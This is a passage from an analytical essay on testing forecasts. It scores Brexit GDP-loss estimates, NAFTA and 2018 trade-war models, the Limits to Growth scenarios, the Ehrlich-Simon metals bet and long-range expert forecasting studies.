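The results are also weaker for some outcomes than for others. Bloom and colleagues found no significant effect on firms' sales or output per worker. When they estimated the effect on value added, the closest measure to GDP in company accounts, the implied loss for the whole economy was 2.3%, and the estimate was not significantly different from zero. They prefer to build up the GDP figure from jobs, capital and total factor productivity, which measures output relative to both labour and capital. They also note that if Brexit raised exposed firms' prices, figures in pounds would understate the fall in volumes. These arguments are reasonable, but the 6% alone does not show that a more direct estimate was less than half as large.

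Bias among the survey's respondents seems a minor problem, although only 24% of the finance chiefs and others on the panel viewed the vote favourably. About 95% of the investment and employment figures came from company accounts, and firms in areas that voted heavily to leave were as likely as others to take part. However, the method can understate the harm because it treats unexposed firms as unharmed. If a hairdresser lost customers because the local factory had stopped hiring, the comparison misses that loss, which is one reason why country-level estimates are larger.

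### Covid and other confounders

A confounder is another cause acting at the same time as the one under study. The Covid pandemic arrived in Britain weeks after the country formally left the EU in January 2020. Trading rules changed in January 2021, during a lockdown, and an energy crisis followed. If the pandemic did more lasting damage in Britain than elsewhere, anyone comparing Britain with other countries will count the extra damage as an effect of Brexit.

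Bloom and colleagues smooth over 2020 in the country data and focus on 2025, when only lasting differences should matter. This deals with the lockdowns themselves, but not with long-term sickness, public debt or some countries' heavier dependence on imported gas. The United States, which makes up most of the artificial UK, produces its own gas and spent very heavily to support its economy.

The firm data allow a better check, since firms reported in the survey how much Covid had changed their sales, jobs and investment. Adding these answers to the equation barely changed the Brexit estimates (β for investment went from −16.5 to −17.0), because the firms Covid hurt most were mostly not the ones most exposed to the EU.

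The year-by-year results are less reassuring. Exposed firms' investment did relatively well in 2019/20 and then fell steeply in 2020/21. That year accounts for about two-fifths of the total investment effect, even after the adjustment for Covid. The trading rules also changed that year, so the fall could well be due to Brexit, but that conclusion depends on managers having correctly separated the effects of Brexit from those of Covid in a survey.

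### How wrong was the 4% forecast?

Studies that the International Monetary Fund collected in 2016 forecast an average long-run loss of 4%. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the loss was 4% to 6% by 2021, so the forecast looks accurate or slightly optimistic. On the latest data, the forecast's accuracy depends on how one measures the outcome.

| How the loss is estimated | Loss (% of GDP) | Loss minus the 4% forecast |
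|---|---|---|
| Firms, directly from value added | 2.3 | −1.7 |
| Firms, from jobs, capital and productivity | 6 | 2 |
| Countries, lowest of five weightings | 6 | 2 |
| Countries, average of five weightings | 8 | 4 |
| Countries, highest of five weightings | 10 | 6 |

The firm-level estimates end in 2023/24 and the country-level estimates in early 2025. Bloom and colleagues prefer two figures for the loss, 6% and 8%, and the forecast was too low by 2 points against the first and 4 points against the second. The choice of weights moves the estimated loss by 4 points, as much as the forecast's error against their central estimate. When Stark scored growth forecasts against five versions of the data, the choice of version changed the size of the errors by about a third. Here the choice of estimate can triple the error, and using the direct estimate from value added reverses the error's sign.

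Most of the evidence favours a substantial loss and counts heavily against forecasts that leaving the EU would make Britain richer. But it is much too imprecise to show whether a forecast of a 4% loss was more accurate than one of 7%.

Averaging the forecasts also hides the conditions each one assumed. The Treasury's long-run study gave three central estimates: a loss of 3.8% if Britain stayed in the single market like Norway, 6.2% with a negotiated trade deal, and 7.5% with no deal. Britain got a negotiated deal, so 6.2% is the figure to score. It almost matches the lower of Bloom and colleagues' two estimates. But the Treasury's forecast was for 2031, 15 years after the vote, and a loss that is still growing could exceed 6.2% by then. The Treasury, which wrongly forecast a recession, may have made one of the better long-run forecasts, but it is too early to be confident.

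Nine studies went into the average. They share data, methods and a single outcome, so they provide about one test between them.

### The right number for the wrong reason

If the loss really was about 4% by 2021, that would seem to support the models behind the forecast. In most of them, leaving the EU raises trade barriers, trade falls, and firms that trade less become less productive. *Brexit’s slow‑burn hit to the UK economy*, by Bloom, Bunn and colleagues, concludes that economists were about right on the size of the loss but wrong on its timing.

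The timing of the damage also matters for the theory, because much of it came before the new trade barriers took effect. Britain kept full access to the EU's market until the end of 2020, and research by Rebecca Freeman and colleagues, which Bloom and colleagues cite, found no significant fall in goods trade with the EU before then. Yet about two-thirds of the total loss in productivity within firms came before mid-2020, when the yearly estimates are added up. The New European reported a similar estimate that the OBR made at the time, before the barriers arrived, that weak business investment had already lowered output by 2%.

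Uncertainty is a large part of the explanation. After the vote, just under 40% of firms named Brexit as one of their three biggest sources of uncertainty, and the share rose to about 55% in early 2019, when Parliament kept rejecting the withdrawal agreement. It did not fall below 40% for good until 2021. A firm that doesn't know whether it will face customs checks has a reason to delay building a factory. When Bloom and colleagues put uncertainty and expected lost sales into the same equation, uncertainty accounted for most of the fall in investment, while expected lost sales mattered more for jobs. Nearly a tenth of finance chiefs were also spending six or more hours a week preparing for Brexit, and productivity grew more slowly in firms whose finance chiefs spent more time on it.

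The long-run forecasts mostly left these costs out. If trade barriers cost 4% and the loss built up evenly over ten years from January 2021, they would account for only 0.4 points by the end of that year. The other 4 or 5 points would have other causes. A forecast can match the total only because two errors cancel, if it counted the trade losses too early and omitted the losses from uncertainty. McFadden's forecast for BART had the same weakness.

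Defenders of the trade models can reasonably reply that firms cut investment in 2017 partly because they expected barriers in 2021, so trade barriers can cause losses before they take effect. Ben Broadbent and colleagues have modelled the vote in roughly this way, as news that exporters would be less productive in future. Uncertainty about barriers, too, matters only because barriers are costly. On this view, the trade models identified the underlying cause but missed how it led to the losses.

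The two accounts imply different future losses. If uncertainty caused most of the loss, some of it should reverse, since by September 2025 only 16% of firms still listed Brexit among their main sources of uncertainty. If trade barriers matter more, the loss should keep growing and be concentrated in firms that trade with the EU. The evidence so far is mixed, because the estimated losses in investment and employment have levelled off while those in GDP and productivity have continued to grow. The Treasury's short-run model is another reason not to judge a model by one number, because it produced by far the worst forecast even though it treated uncertainty as the main cause, which now looks right.

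### NAFTA, industry by industry

A single GDP figure can't distinguish between these explanations, but trade models also predict what will happen to each industry. Timothy Kehoe, an economist at the University of Minnesota, used such predictions to test models of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect between Canada, Mexico and the United States in 1994.

The models divide each economy into industries and calculate how lower tariffs would change prices, production and trade in all of them at once. In 2005 Kehoe compared the predictions of three prominent models with what happened. One, by Drusilla Brown, Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern, predicted that exports relative to GDP would rise by about 4% for Canada, 51% for Mexico and 3% for the United States. Between 1988 and 1999 they rose by 53%, 241% and 19%.

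These totals include the effects of everything else that happened in those eleven years, such as the collapse of the Mexican peso in 1994 and 1995. The pattern across industries is more informative, because an event that raises exports equally in every industry doesn't change their ranking. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual export growth across industries, weighted by how much each industry trades.

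| Exports | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Mexico to the United States | 0.71 |
| United States to Mexico | 0.50 |
| Mexico to Canada | 0.19 |
| United States to Canada | −0.01 |
| Canada to the United States | −0.43 |
| Canada to Mexico | −0.91 |

The average correlation between predicted and actual changes in trade is almost exactly zero. The model had some success with trade between Mexico and the United States, but its predictions for Canada's exports were negatively correlated with the actual changes. Correlation ignores scale, so underestimating the size of the changes would not by itself explain the model's poor results.

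Kehoe traced much of the failure to goods that the three countries had hardly traded before. Models of this kind scale up existing trade. If Canada sells Mexico $1 million of furniture and the model predicts 3% growth, the forecast is $1.03 million, but if Canada sells none, the forecast stays at zero however far the tariff falls. In practice, exports of many of the goods that had hardly been traded multiplied.

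That explanation came after the results were known, so it still had to be tested on new predictions. In 2015, Kehoe, Jack Rossbach and Kim Ruhl turned it into a simple rule that exports will grow fastest in industries where barely traded products make up a larger share of exports. They reported that the rule would have predicted NAFTA's effects better than the original models did, but this is weak evidence because they based the rule on NAFTA's results. They also published predictions for the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, which others can score. Because the rule uses almost no economic theory, it is a useful benchmark for models that rely heavily on theory.

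### Testing a trade model while other things change

Kehoe's comparison still mixes the effects of NAFTA with other shocks that hit particular industries. For example, a fall in the oil price would lower the value of Mexico's oil exports but not of its car exports. Rodrigo Adão, Arnaud Costinot and Dave Donaldson devised a test that allows for such shocks and applied it to the 2018 trade war. The United States raised tariffs on steel, aluminium, washing machines and solar panels from many countries, and on a wide range of Chinese goods. China, the EU, Canada, Mexico and others retaliated.

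The model under test is by Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues, who estimated that the trade war as a whole cost American buyers of imports $51 billion. After adding tariff revenue and the gains of American producers, the net loss to the country was only $7.2 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. Nobody can observe that loss, and in an economy of about $20 trillion it would be invisible in the national accounts. The test therefore uses things that people can observe, such as the trade and prices of individual products. In outline it works like this:

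1. Use the model to calculate how the tariffs alone would have changed each outcome.
2. Record the actual change, which combines the effect of the tariffs with the effects of everything else.
3. Give each outcome a number z for how exposed it was to the new tariffs, relative to the average.
4. Multiply the actual changes by z and add them up. Do the same with the predicted changes, and divide the first total by the second.

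ratio = sum of (z × actual change) / sum of (z × predicted change)

If the model is right, the actual change differs from the predicted one only because of other shocks. If those shocks are unrelated to z, they tend to cancel out across many products, and the ratio should be close to 1. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that the outcomes responded half as strongly as the model predicted.

In an invented example with four products, the average tariff increase is 10 points, so z is 10 for the first two products and −10 for the others.

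| Product | Tariff increase (points) | z | Predicted change in imports (%) | Actual change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | −20 | −14 |
| B | 20 | 10 | −20 | −18 |
| C | 0 | −10 | 4 | 6 |
| D | 0 | −10 | 0 | 4 |

All four predictions are too low because economic growth raised imports of everything. The weighted totals are −420 for the actual changes and −440 for the predicted ones, a ratio of 0.95, so the model passes.

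Product C has no new tariff, but the model predicts that imports of it will rise as buyers switch from product A. An ordinary difference-in-differences estimate would treat C as unaffected. This test avoids this error by comparing the data with the model's full prediction, including such spillovers. Adão, Costinot and Donaldson can also use the comparison to estimate how far off the model's predictions are on average, which is more useful than a pass or a fail.

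The main assumption is that the tariffs were unrelated to other shocks. Governments can choose tariffs for political reasons without invalidating the test, as long as the protected industries were not already heading for unusual growth or decline. American soybeans show how the assumption might fail. China put a 25% tariff on them in July 2018, and weeks later an epidemic of swine fever began killing the Chinese pigs that ate them. In a test based on soybeans alone, the estimated effect of the tariff would include the effect of the epidemic. One such coincidence matters little in a test that covers thousands of products. But governments imposed the tariffs in a few large batches, so there were far fewer independent shocks than products.

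The test also cannot detect an effect that is the same for every product, such as a general loss of business confidence. A model could therefore pass and still be wrong about the total cost to the country.

Economists could score the Brexit trade models in a similar way, by comparing the predicted pattern of trade across industries with the actual one. Some of the 2016 studies calculated the effects of new barriers for each industry, and since January 2021 those barriers have been much higher for some goods, such as fresh food, than for others. The comparison would test the theory behind the 4% figure far more directly than another estimate of GDP would.

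## The Limits to Growth and the Ehrlich-Simon bet: forecasts over decades

*The Limits to Growth*, which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 1972, contains scenarios that run to 2100. The Treasury's long-run Brexit forecast runs only to 2031. The Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people, commissioned the 1972 study. Reason's *The Limits of The Limits to Growth* quotes the study's main conclusion that, if growth continued unchanged, it would reach its limits within a hundred years and probably end in a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity".

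In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon made a ten-year bet on a related question, whether metals would become scarcer. Simon clearly won, but the result was only weak evidence that he was right.

### The World3 model

World3, the computer model behind the book, covers population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. It represents the world as stocks, quantities that build up or run down, such as factories, farmland and ore in the ground. At each step it calculates flows, such as births and investment, from the current stocks, and these flows change the stocks for the next step. The runs start in 1900 and broadly reproduce history up to 1970.

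Some of the model's feedbacks speed up growth. Factories make goods, some of which are used to build new factories, and a larger population has more children. Other feedbacks slow growth down. As the best ores run out, industry has to use more of its capital to extract the rest, which leaves less to invest. Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives, but only after a delay. Such delays let growth continue past the level the planet can support, and then output and population fall.

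In the "standard run", where people behave as before, scarce resources bring down industry, food production and population during this century. With twice the resources, industry grows for longer and pollution causes the collapse. Another scenario adds rapid technological progress. In the "stabilised world", people also limit births and industrial growth, and there is no collapse.

Doubling the resources helps less than one might expect because consumption grows exponentially. If a resource would last R years at today's rate of use, and use grows at rate g, it lasts

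T = ln(1 + gR) / g

years. With 3% growth, a 100-year supply lasts 46 years and a 200-year supply lasts 65.

The team offered the scenarios as general patterns of behaviour, not dated predictions. Each is a conditional forecast with its own assumptions about resources, technology and policy. The book did not predict collapse by 2000, as Turner (2008) points out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, although critics often claim that it did.

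### Objections to the model

Many economists thought the model underestimated how people respond to scarcity. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less, miners look for more and inventors look for substitutes. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) gives the example of Bakelite, an early plastic invented to replace expensive ivory in billiard balls. In their synopsis of the book's 30-year update, Meadows, Randers and Meadows reply that World3 already includes some substitution and better farming methods, and assumes markets direct investment almost without delay.

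Much of the dispute about resources is over how fast efficiency can improve. Suppose output grows by 3% a year and the economy starts with enough of a resource to last 100 years at the current rate of use. If each unit of output keeps needing the same amount of the resource, the supply lasts 46 years. If that amount falls by 3% a year, total use stays constant and the supply lasts 100 years. If it falls by 4% a year, only one percentage point faster, total use shrinks by about 1% a year and the supply never quite runs out.

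Critics also complain that the model is too sensitive. According to a blog post from the Foresight Institute, *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism*, changing just three parameters by 10% prevents the collapse. But small changes to parameters can make a large difference to growth. Suppose industry invests 36% of its output, needs $3 of capital to produce $1 a year, and uses capital that lasts 14 years. Capital then grows by

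0.36/3 − 1/14 = 4.9% a year

If investment falls by a tenth, the capital needed per dollar of output rises by a tenth, and capital wears out a tenth sooner, growth drops to 1.9%. A world growing that slowly might well avoid collapse, which is consistent with the book's argument. The sensitivity is still a serious problem for predicting when a collapse would happen, because nobody knows such parameters for the whole world to within 10%.

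### Fifty years of data

Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 on population, food, industry, services, resources and pollution. The standard run fitted best, and the technology and stabilised-world scenarios fitted poorly. Turner reached the same conclusion in updates in 2012 and 2014.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a 2005 version of the model, with four scenarios and two new variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint. One measure of fit was the normalised root mean square difference, the RMSE divided by the average observed value. If a scenario's population figures are typically off by 0.3 billion when the average is 6 billion, this measure is 5%.

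The scenarios with doubled resources and with rapid technological progress now fitted best, and the stabilised world scenario fitted worst. In both of the best-fitting scenarios, growth in welfare, food and industrial output stops within about a decade, but only the doubled-resources scenario ends in collapse.

*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the parameters of the 2005 model to match the data more closely. The new version still predicts overshoot and collapse, but most variables peak at a higher level and a few years later. The closer fit does not test the model, because the parameters were adjusted to produce it, and the later peaks mean a longer wait before later outcomes can test it.

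*Discovering Limits to Growth* (2011), a post on the blog Do the Math, praises *The Limits to Growth* for closely matching world population thirty years later. A straight-line extrapolation from 1970 does about as well. The world then had about 3.7 billion people and was adding roughly 75 million a year, which gives 5.95 billion in 2000, about 3% too low. A 1980 forecast, quoted in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, was 6.35 billion, about 3% too high. Any theory that reproduced the 1970 trend would have scored well on population.

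The main difficulty is that growth looks much the same whether or not it ends in collapse. In the example with 3% growth, consumption follows exactly the same path for 46 years whether the supply is 100 years' worth, 200 years' worth or unlimited. Thirty years of data that matched this path perfectly would provide no evidence about which supply is right. World3's scenarios differ somewhat in their early decades, but those in which growth continues stay close together until shortly before they peak, and the data are rough. The variables that cause the collapses are the total stock of resources and the total harm from pollution. Nobody can measure either, so researchers have to use stand-ins such as carbon dioxide.

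The data can rule out the stabilised world more easily because it diverged early. But that scenario assumed that people would deliberately limit births and industrial output. Because they did not, the scenario's poor fit doesn't show that the policy would have failed or that collapse is coming.

### A bet on five metals

Simon thought human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, wrote in a column that Simon let anyone who disagreed pick any resource and any future date, and offered to pay if the price had risen. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would.

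The bet ran from 29 September 1980 to 29 September 1990. According to Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), the metals cost $1,003.93 at the end, while consumer prices had risen by 57.4%, so the metals' real price had fallen by about 36%. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. World population grew from 4.4 billion to 5.3 billion over the same period.

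The bet was a far better prediction than most because both sides had agreed on the quantities, the date and the payment, so neither could reinterpret the result. Using it to test a theory of scarcity is harder, because metal prices also depend on recessions, cartels, wars and speculation. Suppose Ehrlich's theory implied a 38% chance that the price would fall over a decade, and Simon's implied 60%. A fall would then favour Simon's theory by only about 1.6 to one.

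Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every starting year from 1900 that the data allowed.

| | 10-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bets | 99 | 84 |
| Share won by Ehrlich | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Ehrlich's average return | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The decade from 1980 was one of Ehrlich's 15 worst, and 1998 to 2008 was his best. Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky. Earlier researchers had judged Simon more favorably. Two of them, who looked only at the ten separate decades of the twentieth century, found that he would have won five by large margins and would also have won a single bet over the whole century.

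The 99 bets overlap, so they are weaker evidence against Simon than 99 independent bets would be. The record contains only about eleven separate decades, and 62% of eleven is about seven wins. Coin tosses would produce at least seven wins out of eleven more than a quarter of the time.

The result also depends on the price index. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* extends the record to 2019 and changes two parts of Kiel and colleagues' method. Even one such change could reverse the result. If wages grow 1.5 percentage points a year faster than consumer prices, measuring metal prices against wages would turn Ehrlich's average ten-year gain of 12.8% into a loss of about 3%.

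A longer bet might not have settled the matter either. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* leaves out tungsten and finds that only copper and chromium were more expensive in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, while only copper and nickel were cheaper in 2024 than in 1900. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, whose study is summarised in Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, found that the five metals cost about as much in 2022 as in 1900. That result fits poorly with a simple theory of growing scarcity, since the world used far more metal in 2022, but it is also not the steady fall that Simon's view might suggest.

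Ehrlich and Simon could not agree on a second bet. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed betting on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare. The two sides disagreed about which predictions followed from their theories, and a bet can test a theory only if its supporters first accept that the prediction follows from it.

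### Early indicators

A long-range forecast can be tested sooner by scoring something the theory predicts will change first. The Ehrlich-Simon bet used metal prices this way, as an early sign of scarcity. For World3's standard run, a better indicator might be the share of the world's capital that goes into extracting resources, because in that scenario the share rises before industry declines. If the share fell for several decades, it would count against the scenario even while output was still growing.

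Economists use a surrogate index to estimate the long-run effects of programmes. They measure a programme's effect on early outcomes, then use older data to estimate how those outcomes relate to the long-run outcome. Suppose a programme adds half a year of schooling, and each extra year goes with 8% higher earnings in the older data. The estimated long-run effect is a 4% increase in earnings.

The estimate assumes that the programme affects earnings only through schooling, and that the older relationship still holds and is causal. If the programme also introduces pupils to employers, and this raises earnings by another 3%, the estimate is too low. If pupils who stay longer at school earn more partly because their families are richer, it is too high.

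*Estimating long-term treatment effects*, by Bernard, Lee and Wang, compared surrogate estimates with the results of nine long-run randomised trials in development economics. The estimates were too low on average, whichever method the researchers used to build the surrogate index. They were also more precise than the direct estimates, so the method can still be useful when a direct estimate is very noisy. No one can check World3 this way, because there is no record of earlier worlds that reached their limits.

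### Forecasting the forecasters

Reciprocal scoring compares forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome. Each forecaster predicts what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say, and the closest prediction wins. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

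In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions that had answers. They randomly assigned some people to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on the outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the method motivates people to forecast carefully when the outcome won't be known in time to reward them.

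The evidence that the scores identify the truth is weaker for questions where forecasters share a mistake. If two groups both put the chance of an event at 5% when it is really 20%, they will score perfectly against each other. A forecaster scored against economists would also have good reason to give a lower risk of collapse this century than one scored against ecologists. The method assumes that the reference group is already accurate on that kind of question, and for forecasts over decades that accuracy is in doubt.

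### Does short-run skill last?

The third shortcut is to trust people who have done well on short-run questions. This is sound only if whatever made them accurate also works over decades. Even establishing short-run skill takes about 100 separate questions, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. Rethink Priorities notes that long-run forecasts on different topics may fail together, since one pandemic can invalidate many predictions made five years earlier.

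*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored some of the few forecasts old enough to test the assumption. In 1988 Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and also asked about changes to national borders. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast had an unfair advantage because it used the frequencies that later occurred.

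| Question | Years ahead | Base rate | No change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

People did better than both benchmarks at 10 and 25 years. Experts did better than non-experts on nuclear weapons but not on borders. For countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72% and non-experts 52%. For the other countries, experts had given 9% and non-experts 13%, so the experts weren't just giving higher probabilities across the board.

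The nuclear result rests on only three events: India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998 and North Korea's in 2006. The results at different horizons are also not independent. Pakistan's tests made all three of the 1997 forecasts about it come true, so anyone who was right about Pakistan at 5 years was likely to be right at 25, and some of the apparent persistence of skill comes from counting the same success three times. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period was calm.

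One check on long-run forecasts needs no waiting at all. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%

Most people who gave a probability of 10% or more for the first five years raised it too little for the longer periods. Nuclear experts came closest to the formula. But a forecaster can match the formula and still be wrong about the first five years, or about whether the risk is constant.

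David Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger found a quicker way to collect long-run outcomes. They used seven years-old randomised trials whose long-run results were not yet out. According to Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, forecasters saw each trial's results from about two years after it began and predicted its results at five to ten years. A prediction for year ten was in effect an eight-year forecast, but the researchers could score it within months.

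The study collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than members of the public. Experienced forecasters also beat academics on the main score, which covers the whole range of outcomes they thought possible. In the 2023 draft, the central estimates of these two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Every group was overconfident, but the experienced forecasters were less so, which largely explains their advantage.

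Neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat simple benchmarks. Advice on forecasting, or more details about the trial or the place, did not make people significantly more accurate. The study has far more forecasts than Tetlock's, but only seven trials to test them on, and forecasting is easier for someone who already knows a programme's two-year effect than for someone predicting the state of the world. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) also found large, lasting benefits from a development programme in Sierra Leone 11 years after it began, but local policymakers had expected even larger ones.

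Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that some simple statistical models were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead, but none was at 50 years.

A good record may also not help much in choosing between forecasts when forecasters agree. In 1997 Tetlock's nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the non-experts put it at 18%. The experts have the better score so far, but the two groups' forecasts for the next hundred years were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%.
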